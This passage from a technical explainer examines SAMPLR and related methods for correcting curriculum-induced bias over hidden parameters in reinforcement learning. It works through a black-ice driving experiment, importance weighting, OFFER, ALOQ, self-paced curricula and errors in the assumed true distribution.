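The last row is the case that Jiang and colleagues prove. Let Ū_θ(π) be the average of Ū(π | τ) over the histories that occur on level θ. They call a policy π *robustly ε-Bayes optimal* if, for every level θ that is possible under the true distribution and every other policy π′,

Ū_θ(π) ≥ Ū_θ(π′) − ε

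Ordinary ε-Bayes optimality requires this only for the average over all levels.

The proof compares the trained student with a policy that is exactly optimal for the grounded objective. The student's shortfall g(θ) is how far its value on level θ falls below that policy's value. If the teacher trains the student only on levels where g is largest, then g(θ) on any level is at most the average of g over the training levels. That average is at most ε, because the student is within ε of optimal on those levels. So g(θ) ≤ ε on every level, including levels that almost never occur on real roads.

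A teacher doesn't have to reach this extreme to be useful, as the middle row of the table shows.

### An optimal student can still do badly on ice

The value Ū_θ(π) is an average over the histories that occur on level θ, with what happens next valued under the true posterior, as though the student might still be on any level that fits the history. It is therefore not the return that the policy earns on θ.

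In the earlier driving example with 5 percent ice, the best policy is to drive slowly after a slip and fast otherwise. On an icy road the wheels slip 60 percent of the time, so this policy earns an average of 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × (−40) = −12.4 points. A driver who knew about the ice would earn 6. The regret in the usual sense is therefore 18.4 points, but the shortfall g is zero, because driving fast is the right decision when the wheels haven't slipped and ice is rare.

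The comparison policy in the theorem has no access to θ either, so the comparison excludes irreducible regret. "Robust" is therefore a narrower claim than it sounds. A robustly optimal car handles the situations that icy roads create, such as a skid, as well as its information allows, but it may still drive onto the ice at full speed.

SAMPLR does not always minimize worst-case regret in the usual sense, as Mead and colleagues define it. Jiang and colleagues write that SAMPLR inherits this property from PLR⊥, but that can be true only if regret means the shortfall g. In the fruit-choice game with apple correct 70 percent of the time, a grounded student always eats the banana, so its worst-case regret is 3. The minimax-regret student lowers this to 2.31 by mixing its choices.

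### What the theorem needs from the teacher

The same distinction affects the proof, which works only if the teacher maximizes g. The T-mazes of Beukman and colleagues are a counterexample for a teacher that maximizes ordinary regret. A student that guesses in a T-maze has no shortfall, but its regret is high, so the teacher keeps choosing T-mazes. The student is then optimal on its training levels, with ε = 0, and can still be 0.9 short on ordinary mazes.

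SAMPLR's actual score is positive value loss computed from fictitious transitions, which measures neither quantity. When outcomes are random, part of the score comes from luck, so it can be high even when the student has nothing left to learn. In the fruit game with apple correct 70 percent of the time, a student that always eats the banana has no shortfall. But its reward is still 7 points above its prediction on 30 percent of its fictitious attempts, so the score for this final step averages 2.1.

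Another condition is that training reaches equilibrium, with the student within ε of optimal on exactly the levels where it falls furthest short. The replay rule in the driving task was not built to meet this condition. Only 30 percent of the replay probability depended on the scores, and that part was divided among levels in proportion to their scores instead of going entirely to the highest-scoring ones. Even if the scores were exact and the full 30 percent went to the worst levels, the limit would be ε/0.3, or about 3.3ε. The buffer's normal operation weakens that limit further.

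Read literally, the definition itself can also rank a worse policy above a better one, because Jiang and colleagues let the histories on level θ depend on the policy that they are evaluating. Suppose the student can test its brakes as in the earlier example, but with a penalty of 3 points. Taking the test is worth 6.8 points, while skipping it and driving fast is worth 7.5. On a dry road, a student that takes the test has two histories: the start, worth 6.8, and the moment after the test, when it knows the road is dry and can expect 10. If both count equally, its average is 8.4. A student that skips the test has only the start, worth 7.5, so the definition ranks taking the test higher on dry roads, even though it is the worse policy.

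The proof avoids this problem if it evaluates both policies on the histories that the trained student reaches. That reading also fits the training algorithm, PPO, which improves the student's actions after histories the student has reached.

Both results also assume that the belief model is exact. If it instead gives values that are off by at most η for every policy after every history, the student's shortfall can grow from ε to at most ε + 2η.

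### The black-ice experiment

Jiang and colleagues built the driving task from CarRacingBezier, a simulator that generates each training track by drawing a closed curve through 12 random control points. The student receives a small overhead color image of the car and the nearby track, and controls steering, acceleration and braking. Driving over all the tiles of a track earns 1,000 points, and each step subtracts 0.1 points, so the return depends on how far and how fast the car drives. An episode ends early if the car goes too far off the track.

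Tiles with black ice have a friction coefficient of zero, so the car can't accelerate or brake on them. They look like any other tile. As before, each training track has an ice rate q drawn from Beta(1, 15), the true distribution.

The experiment compared domain randomization, PLR⊥, PLR⊥ with naive grounding, and SAMPLR, with 10 training runs of 5 million steps per method. Domain randomization drew its levels from the true distribution. The tests used Formula 1 tracks, which are much longer and more complex than the training tracks. In some tests the ice followed the true distribution, and in others Jiang and colleagues fixed the ice rate at a much higher value. The table shows the average return and its standard error over the 10 runs.

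| Ice in the test | Domain randomization | PLR⊥ | Naive grounding | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 581 ± 23 | 543 ± 21 | 618 ± 6 | 616 ± 6 |
| q = 0.2 | 332 ± 63 | 323 ± 60 | 363 ± 15 | 393 ± 13 |
| q = 0.4 | 94.7 ± 41 | 43 ± 38 | 75 ± 39 | 195 ± 11 |
| q = 0.6 | −76.3 ± 24 | −115 ± 12 | −79 ± 25 | −1 ± 17 |
| q = 0.8 | −131.1 ± 11 | −151 ± 6 | −139 ± 9 | −111 ± 7 |

On the true distribution, SAMPLR and naive grounding scored within about 2 points of each other, as the theory predicts, since both have the same optimum. The standard error of the difference is about 8.5 points, so the data are consistent with SAMPLR scoring up to about 20 points lower, but not with it driving so cautiously that it does very badly on dry roads.

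PLR⊥ came last, and its students scored 75 points less than those trained with naive grounding. The two methods differed only in that the PLR⊥ teacher could also select the ice, so this comparison is the most direct evidence in the driving task that selecting a hidden parameter does harm.

SAMPLR's advantage appears on icier tracks. At q = 0.4, its students scored about twice as many points as students trained with domain randomization and 120 more than those trained with naive grounding. Their scores also varied less from run to run, with a standard error of 11 compared with about 40 for each of the other methods.

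No method made the car robust to heavy ice. SAMPLR's return fell by about two thirds between the true distribution and q = 0.4. At q = 0.8, all four methods in the table had negative returns, meaning that the time penalty exceeded everything the car earned from driving. Even the best possible policy might not do well there, since the car can't brake or accelerate on four tiles in five. Without a reference policy, the returns can't show how close any student came to robust ε-Bayes optimality.

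### Far outside the training data

The icier tests were also far from anything the students had trained on. Under Beta(1, 15), a track's ice rate exceeds q with probability (1 − q)^15.

| Ice rate above | Share of tracks |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 in 28 |
| 0.4 | 1 in 2,100 |
| 0.6 | 1 in 930,000 |
| 0.8 | 1 in 30 billion |

SAMPLR's teacher could make icy tracks more common only by keeping those that the generator happened to produce. If an episode lasts 125 decisions, the length of one PPO rollout in this task, 5 million steps contain 40,000 episodes, about half of them on new tracks. Among 20,000 new tracks, about nine would have an ice rate above 40 percent, and there would be a 2 percent chance of at least one above 60 percent. If the teacher had kept only the 500 iciest, their ice rates would have averaged about 27 percent.

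At q = 0.6, therefore, SAMPLR's students were almost certainly using skills they had learned on less icy tracks. Shared support holds in theory, because Beta(1, 15) allows every ice rate between 0 and 1, but much of that range is never sampled in a run of this length.

### Why PLR⊥ trained on less ice

PLR⊥'s students drove over a smaller share of icy tiles than domain randomization's students did, while SAMPLR's students drove over a larger share. The PLR⊥ result is unexpected because a teacher that looks for weaknesses should choose ice, as the self-driving example in the paper's introduction assumes.

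Jiang and colleagues explain this by the size of the returns. Regret is a difference in points, so it can be larger on a track where a good driver can earn more. For example, if the best policy earns 900 points on a dry track and the student earns 750, the regret is 150. If the best policy earns 200 on an icy track and the student earns 100, the regret is 100, even though the student earns only half of what is possible. Positive value loss adds to the effect because it is biased toward lucky levels. SAMPLR's fictitious transitions mostly remove this bias.

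Jiang and colleagues do not explain why SAMPLR's scores then favored ice. One possibility is that outcomes on ice vary widely, because a skidding car may recover or leave the track. Positive value loss counts only outcomes that are better than predicted, so it gives such situations high scores.

PLR⊥ selected too little ice, so the experiment never produced the overcautious driver that motivated the work. If PLR⊥'s students had a biased belief, they underestimated how common ice was. They also had less practice handling skids, and the results can't separate the effect of such a belief from the effect of less practice.

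The comparison between PLR⊥ and SAMPLR has a similar problem, because the methods differ both in which tracks they select and in what the student learns from each step. A cleaner test would train another student on the same tracks that SAMPLR selects, but with ordinary transitions. If that student drove too slowly on dry roads and SAMPLR's student did not, the difference would be due to the correction. Jiang and colleagues do not report such a test.

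### How strong the evidence is

Jiang and colleagues report that SAMPLR's advantage over all the other methods is statistically significant, with p < 0.001 at q = 0.4 and q = 0.6 and p < 0.05 at q = 0.8. They do not name the test. Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming that the two groups have equal variance, gives weaker results with each of the 10 runs counted as one observation. The table shows approximate two-sided p-values, calculated from the published averages and standard errors.

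| Ice rate | SAMPLR vs. domain randomization | SAMPLR vs. naive grounding | SAMPLR vs. PLR⊥ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.003 |
| 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.02 | below 0.001 |
| 0.8 | 0.14 | 0.03 | below 0.001 |

Counting every track or episode as a separate observation would produce smaller p-values, which may account for the difference. But episodes driven by the same network aren't independent evidence about a training method. The rows of the table aren't independent either, because every test used the same 10 students per method. SAMPLR's advantage over naive grounding on icy tracks is probably real, but confirming it would take more runs.

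Two choices in the setup favored domain randomization. It trained on every episode, while the PLR-based methods trained on only half of theirs, so its students received twice as many updates from the same number of steps. When Jiang and colleagues plotted performance against updates instead of steps, SAMPLR and naive grounding overtook it much earlier in training. The researchers also chose the learning rate and three other shared PPO settings based on how well domain randomization performed on the Italian, Singaporean and German Formula 1 tracks with q = 0.2. The tests used the full set of tracks, so the results at q = 0.2 are less independent of the tuning than those at higher ice rates.

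The larger gap between the theory and the experiment is the student's memory. Step 1 of the optimality proof requires a policy that can act differently after every history, but the driving network has almost no memory, so the proof does not apply to it. SAMPLR's good result on the true distribution is therefore an empirical finding about this task.

A student with memory could notice that a track is unusually icy and slow down. The driving network can hardly do that, so its gains on icy tracks at q = 0.4 more likely come from better car control during and after a skid, or from a driving style that is slightly safer everywhere. We don't yet know how much more a recurrent network would gain.

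The driving task is the paper's only test of fictitious transitions, because SAMPLR is the same as naive grounding in the fruit-choice task. The test was also favorable to SAMPLR, because the posterior and the second simulator were both exact.

### Later work

Jiang and colleagues presented SAMPLR in the main track of NeurIPS 2022. There seems to be no paper from 2025 or 2026 that replicates the driving experiment or trains an agent with SAMPLR, though a less visible one may exist.

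Recent work on curricula mostly compares against methods other than SAMPLR. *TRACED* (2025), a method for estimating regret, describes five baselines: domain randomization, PLR⊥, ACCEL (which makes small edits to stored levels), CENIE (which also looks for novel levels) and ADD (which generates levels with a diffusion model guided by regret). *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* selects levels by learnability, which can also shift the distribution of hidden parameters.

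Among later papers, *Curriculum Generation under Structured Parametric Environments for Robust Navigation Policies* (2026) has the closest setting and also uses a modified car-racing simulator. Its method adjusts continuous environment parameters by gradient and adds a term to the objective that regularizes shifts in the training distribution, so that the curriculum changes more stably. The paper compares this method with random sampling, manual curricula and several adaptive methods over five runs, but not with SAMPLR.

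Even researchers close to the original work have moved in other directions. Michael Dennis, a co-author of the SAMPLR paper, also worked on the study of training stability by Obando-Ceron and colleagues, which cites two earlier papers on level replay but not SAMPLR. In his thesis, Jiang lists three extensions of level replay that he contributed to:

- MAESTRO, for two-player games, selects opponents together with levels.
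- WAKER selects environments where a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next, makes its largest errors.
- GROOVE selects environments for training part of a learning algorithm itself.

All three build on PLR without SAMPLR's correction, and the bias could arise in them too. For instance, if an agent trained with MAESTRO can't tell which opponent it faces, it may come to expect the opponents that the curriculum favors.

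Jiang suggests that fictitious transitions could correct nearly any automatic curriculum. The lack of uptake isn't evidence against this, because many standard benchmarks have few hidden parameters that affect the best action, so there is little bias to correct. SAMPLR is also harder to set up and slower to run than ordinary PLR⊥.

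## Correcting by reweighting or by returning to the true distribution

Importance weighting, the standard remedy for covariate shift in supervised learning, doesn't require the second simulator or the true posterior that SAMPLR needs. The teacher chooses levels freely, the student plays them unchanged, and the learning algorithm multiplies each episode's contribution by P̄(θ)/P(θ), the level's true frequency divided by its frequency in training.

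Suppose that 1 percent of real roads are icy but the teacher puts ice on 50 percent of training roads. An icy episode then gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 and a dry one 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. The weighted average return is

0.5 × 0.02 × (return on ice) + 0.5 × 1.98 × (return on dry roads)

which equals 1 percent of the first return plus 99 percent of the second, the true average. A student that maximizes it makes the right decisions for real roads.

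But with weights, ice again has little influence on learning. Better recovery from skids still raises the average return by only 0.2 points, as in the earlier example, even if the student now skids in half of its episodes. The extra ice does make the estimate more accurate, because 1,000 episodes contain 500 icy ones instead of about 10.

The developer also has to know P(θ). This is easy if the teacher samples from a formula, but PLR⊥ replays levels from a buffer that keeps changing, so the developer would have to estimate, for example, the share of icy levels in recent training. Reweighting also can't correct for levels that never appear in training.

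### When every tile has its own draw

If the simulator draws ice separately for each tile, the weight of a track is the product of the weights of its tiles. Suppose a track has 20 tiles, each with a 1 percent chance of ice in reality and 50 percent in training. On real roads, 82 percent of such tracks have no ice. In training, only about one in a million is ice-free, and its weight is 1.98²⁰, or about 860,000. The student spends nearly all its time on tracks with tiny weights, and then a single episode on an ice-free track outweighs all the earlier ones combined. Capping the weights would prevent this but bring back some of the bias.

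Dividing the number of episodes by the average squared weight gives a rough estimate of how many unweighted episodes would be equally informative. With one draw per road, the average squared weight is 1.96, so weighting wastes about half the data. With 20 draws, the average squared weight is about 700,000.

### OFFER

The noise depends on which levels the teacher picks, so a teacher could pick levels that reduce it. *OFFER* (Ciosek and Whiteson, 2017) takes this approach by alternating between two updates. The first improves the policy using weighted episodes. The second adjusts the distribution of training environments, called the proposal distribution, to lower the variance of the first update.

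They tested OFFER on mountain car, a standard task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. In 1 percent of episodes, a rare event shifted the landscape and multiplied all penalties by 1,000. When the student could see whether the rare event had occurred, OFFER learned to include it in about 80 percent of training episodes. When the event was hidden and the student needed one policy for both cases, OFFER included it in about 90 percent. In both versions, OFFER did much better over 48 runs than the same learning algorithm trained on the true distribution. In the visible version, the ordinary algorithm improved on normal episodes, but these contributed almost nothing to the average penalty.

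Importance sampling has the least variance when it draws each case in proportion to its true probability times the size of its contribution. That product is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 for the rare event and 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 for normal episodes, so the rare event should make up 91 percent of training, close to the earlier 90 percent.

The same rule would still give the student little practice on black ice. If icy episodes changed the policy five times as strongly as dry ones, and 1 percent of real roads were icy, the best share of icy episodes in training would be only about 5 percent. OFFER gives the student practice with rare events that strongly affect the average return. Jiang and colleagues similarly write that OFFER optimizes expected return, whereas they want a policy that is robust in every setting.

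Ciosek and Whiteson prove that OFFER converges to a locally optimal policy under certain conditions, one of which is that the proposal distribution gives every possible outcome a nonzero probability. Under these conditions, a poor proposal only slows convergence, but the slowdown can be severe in practice because their formula multiplies together one weight per time step. *Alternating Optimisation and Quadrature for Robust Control* (Paul, Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues, 2016) points out that the estimates become unstable unless the environment variable affects only the initial state. The mountain car experiments avoid this problem because the simulator samples the rare event once per episode.

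*FIRE*, the server-failure system, also samples failures according to how much they contribute to total costs. Its basic algorithm is a form of Q-learning, which learns from one transition at a time, so it doesn't need to multiply weights over a whole episode.

### ALOQ

Paul and colleagues avoid weights altogether. Their method, ALOQ, fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a prediction and a measure of its uncertainty, to the return as a function of both the policy and the hidden environment variable. Each round has four steps:

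1. ALOQ picks a policy whose average return could be high, given what the model predicts and how uncertain it is.
2. It picks the environment setting that would most reduce the uncertainty about that policy's average. This step is called Bayesian quadrature.
3. It runs the simulator once with this pair and updates the model.
4. It runs the simulator again with the policy that currently looks best, to check the estimate.

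The model averages over the true distribution, so the choice of trials affects how accurate the average is but not which distribution it is taken over.

In one experiment, a robot arm had to reach a target near a wall whose exact position was unknown. The arm position that reached the target exactly had a 12 percent chance of a collision. In another, some angles of the first joint had a 5 percent chance of breaking it. The table gives the median expected cost over 20 runs.

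| Method | Wall | Breaking joint |
|---|---|---|
| ALOQ | 8.9 | 7.7 |
| ALOQ with random environment settings | 16.4 | 15.4 |
| Bayesian optimization that treats the environment as noise | 40.0 | 100.6 |
| TRPO, a policy-gradient method | 28.3 | 148.0 |

Paul and colleagues also gave TRPO and a simpler policy-gradient method 10,000 simulator runs. Both settled on a poor policy early and never recovered, because their runs included too few of the rare events. Both methods solved the tasks when there was no wall or breakage.

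Paul and colleagues also used ALOQ to find a gait for a six-legged robot that might have damaged legs. Each of the two front and two back legs had a 10 percent chance of being shorter and a 5 percent chance of being missing, which gives 81 combinations. For a trial on a physical robot, they limited the damage to the back legs, and the policy performed well.

The method suits small problems with slow simulators. The arm's policy consisted of three joint angles, and the search for a walking policy had six dimensions, far fewer than the thousands or millions of parameters in a neural network. The method's computation also grows with the cube of the number of trials, so doubling the trials multiplies the computation by about eight.

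### A weight with the same objective as SAMPLR

The weight P̄(θ)/P(θ) corrects two things at once: how often each history occurs and what the student should believe after it. SAMPLR corrects only the second. A weight can do the same. After history τ, the levels in training follow P(θ | τ), and SAMPLR's objective requires an average over P̄(θ | τ):

Σ_θ P̄(θ | τ) · Ū(π | τ, θ) = Σ_θ P(θ | τ) · [P̄(θ | τ) / P(θ | τ)] · Ū(π | τ, θ)

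The right-hand side is an average over real training episodes, each multiplied by the ratio in brackets. By Bayes' rule, this ratio is

P̄(θ | τ) / P(θ | τ) = [P̄(θ) / P(θ)] · [P(τ) / P̄(τ)]

The second factor cancels the correction to how often each history occurs. The weights therefore average 1 after every history, and the histories that the teacher has made common stay common. The student applies the weight to everything that happens after τ, so an episode's weight changes at each step.

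The next table returns to the example with 5 percent ice in reality and 40 percent in training.

| Weight | Icy road | Dry road |
|---|---|---|
| Level weight, whatever the history | 0.125 | 1.58 |
| Posterior ratio after an early slip | 0.3 | 3.8 |
| Posterior ratio after no slip | 0.1 | 1.27 |
| Posterior ratio once the student knows the surface | 1 | 1 |

In the last row, data from a car already sliding on ice gets full weight in training, whereas the level weight would be one eighth. This removes the main drawback of ordinary importance weighting.

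The posterior ratio can also work where fictitious transitions fail. In the earlier two-step drive, a student with an untrained value function estimated the advantage of driving fast at −16 instead of the true +1.5, because the later error came from the teacher's road. With weights, the student subtracts its prediction of 6 from the actual return and multiplies the difference by the ratio. This gives 1.583 × (10 − 6) = 6.33 on dry roads and 0.125 × (−40 − 6) = −5.75 on icy ones. The average over 60 percent dry and 40 percent icy roads is +1.5, whatever the student predicted after its first step.

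The weighted estimate is even less noisy in this case, with a standard deviation of about 5.9 points, compared with 10.9 for SAMPLR's estimate with a perfect value function. SAMPLR's estimate varies more because one fictitious transition in twenty contains a loss of 46 points and the rest contain small gains. Sampling ice often and giving it a small weight produces a steadier estimate than sampling it rarely at full weight. OFFER exploits this effect.

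The comparison reverses when many hidden draws lie ahead. For the car that has crossed three icy tiles and seven dry ones, the next tile has about a 15 percent chance of being icy under the true posterior and 39 percent under the Beta(4, 4) curriculum. If the student learns only from the next tile, the average squared weight is 1.23, so 1,000 steps are equivalent to about 810 unweighted ones. If it learns from the whole rest of a long track, the average squared weight approaches 570, and 1,000 episodes are equivalent to about two unweighted ones. Learning from one tile at a time limits the noise, but the student then relies on its value function for the rest of the track, as SAMPLR does.

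Weighting takes less computation because it needs no second simulator and no resets in the middle of an episode. However, it requires both the curriculum's posterior and the true one, while SAMPLR needs only the true one and can draw a dry tile ahead even if every tile in the curriculum is icy. Jiang and colleagues did not test SAMPLR against any form of weighting, so it isn't clear which would have done better in the driving task. A natural choice would be to use weights when the simulator draws the hidden parameter once per episode, and fictitious transitions when it draws the parameter on every tile.

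### Curricula that end at the true distribution

A developer can also let the teacher distort the distribution early in training, then train the student on the true distribution in the last phase. This requires no weights or belief model, and the developer doesn't have to decide which parameters are hidden.

*Self-paced* methods work this way. *Self-Paced Contextual Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a series of intermediate distributions that trade off reward against progress toward the target. Klink, D'Eramo and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Paced Deep Reinforcement Learning*, extended the idea to neural networks. In the notation used here, they maximize

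J(P, π) − α · D_KL(P ‖ P̄)

over both the policy π and the training distribution P. J is the average return on P, and D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far P is from the true distribution. The teacher starts with α = 0, which favors levels where the student already does well, and a growing α then pulls P toward P̄. Unlike a regret-seeking teacher, it moves from easy levels to the real ones.

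One task was to steer a sliding object through a narrow gate on a frictionless surface. The curriculum started with wide gates and could also vary the friction. With PPO, students reached an average reward of 9.35 over 20 runs, compared with 2.46 when they trained on the target task from the start and 0.53 on random tasks. *A Probabilistic Interpretation of Self-Paced Learning with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (2021) attributes the advantage over other curricula partly to the target, because methods without a target spend less time on relevant tasks. *Self Paced Gaussian Contextual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also makes easier settings more likely at first, then shifts gradually toward the target.

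The experiments of Klink and colleagues show that these curricula speed up learning. They don't test whether the curricula remove CICS, because the policy either received the task parameters as input or could infer them from the starting state.

A curriculum can also fail to reach the target distribution. Klink and colleagues plot the training distributions of three runs on a task where a robot arm catches balls. After 200 iterations, two matched the target and the third covered only half of it. If the missing half had differed from the covered half in a hidden parameter, that student would have finished training with the wrong beliefs about it.

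Klink, D'Eramo and colleagues (2023), in *On the Benefit of Optimal Transport for Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, identified two other weaknesses. A curriculum based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence can jump from easy to hard levels, skipping those in between. A teacher that only has to keep the average return above a threshold can do so by mixing very easy levels with very hard ones.

CURROT measures the difference between two distributions by how far probability has to move between levels to turn one into the other (the Wasserstein distance). It considers only levels where the student's return is at least δ, and picks the distribution over them that is closest to the target. The method depends on a good measure of distance between levels. In a maze where the agent had to go around a long wall, CURROT reached an average return of 0.62 with shortest-path distance and 0 with straight-line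 distance.

The return threshold, δ, becomes a problem when a parameter is hidden. In the earlier driving example with 5 percent ice, even the best policy averages −12.4 points on icy roads. If δ is zero, CURROT never includes icy roads, however long the student trains. The student learns to drive fast even after a slip and averages 7.5 points on real roads instead of 8.5. Its return on ice is −40, even further below the threshold. *Causal-Paced Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which builds on CURROT, describes a threshold that decreases over time. If it fell far enough, the curriculum could include icy roads.

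If the curriculum does reach the true distribution, the student may still forget what it learned about rare cases. Skids are as scarce in the last phase as under naive grounding, so the student could gradually get worse at recovering from them with little effect on its average return.

A short last phase might be enough to correct the student's beliefs without losing the skill. With 5 percent ice, seven in eight real drives begin without a slip, so the student gets plenty of practice at the decision the curriculum distorted. Because the phase is short, the student also has less time to forget how to recover from a skid. This is only a plausible guess, because the experiments in both papers by Klink and colleagues measure overall performance on the target distribution. A direct test would compare skid recovery before and after the last phase.

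### Making the parameter less hidden

If the student could measure the road surface, the frequency of ice in training would matter much less. The simplest way to measure it is with a better sensor. If none exists, the student can sometimes infer the parameter from how the environment responds to its actions.

In *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) trained simulated robots whose friction, mass, inertia, damping and gravity changed from episode to episode. They first collected 1,000 episodes and trained a set of basis functions, networks whose weighted sums can approximate many dynamics. During an episode, the program finds the weights that best fit the transitions seen so far and passes them to the policy along with the state, so the policy can adapt without retraining.

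A second component, the shield, uses the inferred dynamics to predict the results of several possible actions and rejects those that might be unsafe. Its safety margin depends on the size of recent prediction errors. In tests with parameter values outside the training range, the full method generally balanced reward and safety better than six other methods, even though those methods received the true parameter values. The evidence comes from three training runs per method, all in simulation.

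Friction that stays constant throughout an episode affects every step, so the student can identify it quickly. At the start, though, the student has no transitions to learn from. Kwon and colleagues report averages over whole episodes, which can hide mistakes in the first few steps.

The early error is easy to calculate for the icy road. Suppose the road is either icy or dry all the way, and the chance of a slip at each step is still 60 percent on ice and 10 percent on a dry road. The table shows the belief that the road is icy after several steps without a slip.

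| Steps without a slip | 5% of roads icy | 40% of roads icy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 40% |
| 1 | 2.3% | 22.9% |
| 2 | 1.0% | 11.6% |
| 3 | 0.5% | 5.5% |

With the threshold for driving slowly at 8 percent, the student from the curriculum is too cautious for the first three decisions and then drives correctly. In the earlier example, where the ice rate varied between tracks, it took 43 tiles to start driving correctly. Three slow steps are a small loss on a long drive, but they matter more if the first decisions are hard to undo, such as which road to take.

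Inference works less well for patches of black ice. Driving on dry asphalt reveals the friction under the wheels but not whether the next tile is icy. A shield has the same limitation because its margin can widen only after the car moves unexpectedly.

Even if the student is given a belief calculated with the true prior, the developer still has to correct the training outcomes, for example with weights or fictitious transitions. After a drive begins without a slip, that belief would be a 2.3 percent chance of ice. But in training, 22.9 percent of the roads with that reading would be icy. Because the student learns from what happens on those roads, it would learn to drive slowly when the reading is 2.3 percent.

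### The corrections compared

| Correction | What it needs to know | What it optimizes | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive grounding | Which parameters are hidden, and their true distribution | Return with true hidden frequencies, on visible settings the teacher picks | Rare hidden events stay rare in training |
| SAMPLR | The true posterior after each history, and how to reset the simulator mid-episode | Decisions after the histories in the curriculum, under true beliefs | Poor memory or inaccurate value predictions; slower training |
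| Level weights | True and curriculum frequencies of each level | Average return on the true distribution | Many separate draws; rare events have little influence |
| OFFER | The true distribution, and the probability of each episode under the proposal | The same average, with less noise | Draws at many time steps; rare events that barely affect the average |
| ALOQ | The true distribution | The same average, estimated by a statistical model | Policies with many parameters; large numbers of trials |
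| Posterior-ratio weights | True and curriculum posteriors after each history | The same objective as SAMPLR | Many hidden draws ahead; settings missing from the curriculum |
| Curriculum that ends at the target | The target distribution and, for CURROT, a distance between levels | Return on the true distribution in the last phase | Levels that stay below the return threshold; rare skills may fade |
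| Online inference | Data that cover the possible dynamics | Return on the training distribution, with more information | The start of an episode; parameters that past steps don't reveal |

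## When the true distribution is unknown or wrongly estimated

Grounding makes the student optimal for whatever distribution the developer supplies. If 5 percent of roads are icy and the developer enters 1 percent, both naive grounding and SAMPLR will train the student as if 1 percent were icy.

### Where the numbers come from

The rules of a game of chance give the exact odds, but in other settings, Jiang and colleagues note, the true distribution often comes from empirical data. If sampling from it takes a lot of resources, they suggest estimating it from samples already collected during training and using the estimate in the belief model, from which SAMPLR draws hidden parameters. They did not test this suggestion. In their black-ice experiment, they assumed a "true" distribution in which most days have little or no ice.

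An estimate made during training has to count only PLR⊥'s new draws, not the levels the teacher replays. In the first example, counting the buffer would give 40 percent ice instead of 5 percent.

Records can be biased too. People drive less on icy days, so data from their cars will contain too little ice, while a sensor at a notoriously icy bend will record too much. Frequencies also change over time. *Policy Gradient Learning for Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2026) gives the example of demand for goods, which is hard to estimate precisely and can vary with the seasons, structural change and outside shocks. Jiang and colleagues warn that a policy grounded in a biased estimate of user demographics may still favor some groups.

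### What a small sample can settle

In the fruit-choice game, always eating the apple is best only if apple is correct more than 10/13 (about 77 percent) of the time. Suppose the true figure is 70 percent, but the developer estimates it from 20 sampled levels. The estimate exceeds the threshold if apple is correct in at least 16 of them, which happens 24 percent of the time. In those cases, the student learns to eat the apple and averages 2.1 points instead of 3.0.

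| Samples | Chance that the student learns to eat the apple | Average return over all possible samples |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 53% | 2.52 |
| 20 | 24% | 2.79 |
| 100 | 8% | 2.93 |
| 500 | Below 0.1% | 3.00 |

Rare events require more data. Suppose a developer checks a road on 60 days and never finds ice. If the daily rate were 4.9 percent, there would still be a 5 percent chance of 60 ice-free days, so the 95 percent upper bound on the rate is about 5 percent. In the earlier driving example, the student should slow down after an early slip if more than 1.4 percent of roads are icy. Sixty ice-free days are too few to show whether the rate is below that threshold. The developer would need about 210 to bring the upper bound down to 1.4 percent.

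With so little data, the estimate depends on the developer's starting assumptions. If the developer first assumed that every ice rate was equally plausible, the chance of ice on the next day is 1/62, or 1.6 percent, and the student should slow down after a slip. If the developer started from a Beta(1, 15) prior, the chance is 1/76, or 1.3 percent, and the student should keep driving fast.

Both calculations treat the days as independent. Icy days cluster in cold spells, so 60 days from one winter contain less information than 60 independent days would. Sixty days of summer data provide almost no evidence about how often ice occurs in January.

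### Errors in the prior, the posterior and the support

A wrong prior has the same effect as an uncorrected curriculum, so any estimate between 1.4 and 16.4 percent ice still leads to the right policy. An estimate of 1 percent lowers the student's average from 8.5 points to 7.5, and an estimate of 20 percent lowers it to 6.

Tests in the simulator won't reveal this error if they use the same estimate. With 1 percent ice in the simulator, the wheels slip at the start of 10.5 percent of simulated drives, compared with 12.5 percent of real ones. The developer would need about 1,900 real drives to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm.

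The posterior can be wrong even if the prior is right. Suppose a learned belief model ignores slips and gives a 5 percent chance of ice after every history. Its predictions look accurate on average, since 5 percent of roads are icy. But after a slip, the fictitious transitions contain ice 5 percent of the time instead of 24 percent. Driving fast then appears to be worth 7.5 points when it is worth −2. To find such errors, the developer has to check the predictions separately for different kinds of history.

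A learned posterior's errors can also be inconsistent across histories, so that its predictions don't follow from any single prior. The student may then not act like a Bayesian, and the proof that SAMPLR's objective gives the right decisions may not apply, because it relies on a Bayesian's plans being consistent over time.

A representative sample contains few icy roads. If ice is either present or absent, the developer can instead train the belief model on equal numbers of icy and dry roads and correct its output afterwards. With equal numbers, the odds of ice after a slip are 6:1. The true prior odds are 1:19 instead of 1:1, so the corrected odds are 6:19, a probability of 24 percent. If the developer later gets a better estimate of the ice rate, the same correction works, but the student then needs retraining.

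After 60 ice-free days, a developer might also enter an ice rate of zero. PLR⊥ draws its new levels from the supplied distribution, so no icy road would reach the buffer. Even if another teacher generated icy roads itself, SAMPLR's fictitious simulator would never put ice ahead of the car. The zero rate breaks the shared-support assumption, and SAMPLR's guarantees don't cover levels with probability zero.

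A very small prior probability is much less harmful than a prior of zero. If the prior probability of ice is 0.1 percent and each slip is six times as likely on ice, three slips raise the probability to 18 percent. If the prior is zero, the probability stays at zero after any number of slips. If the car then observes something that only ice could cause, Bayes' rule gives zero divided by zero, so the posterior is undefined.

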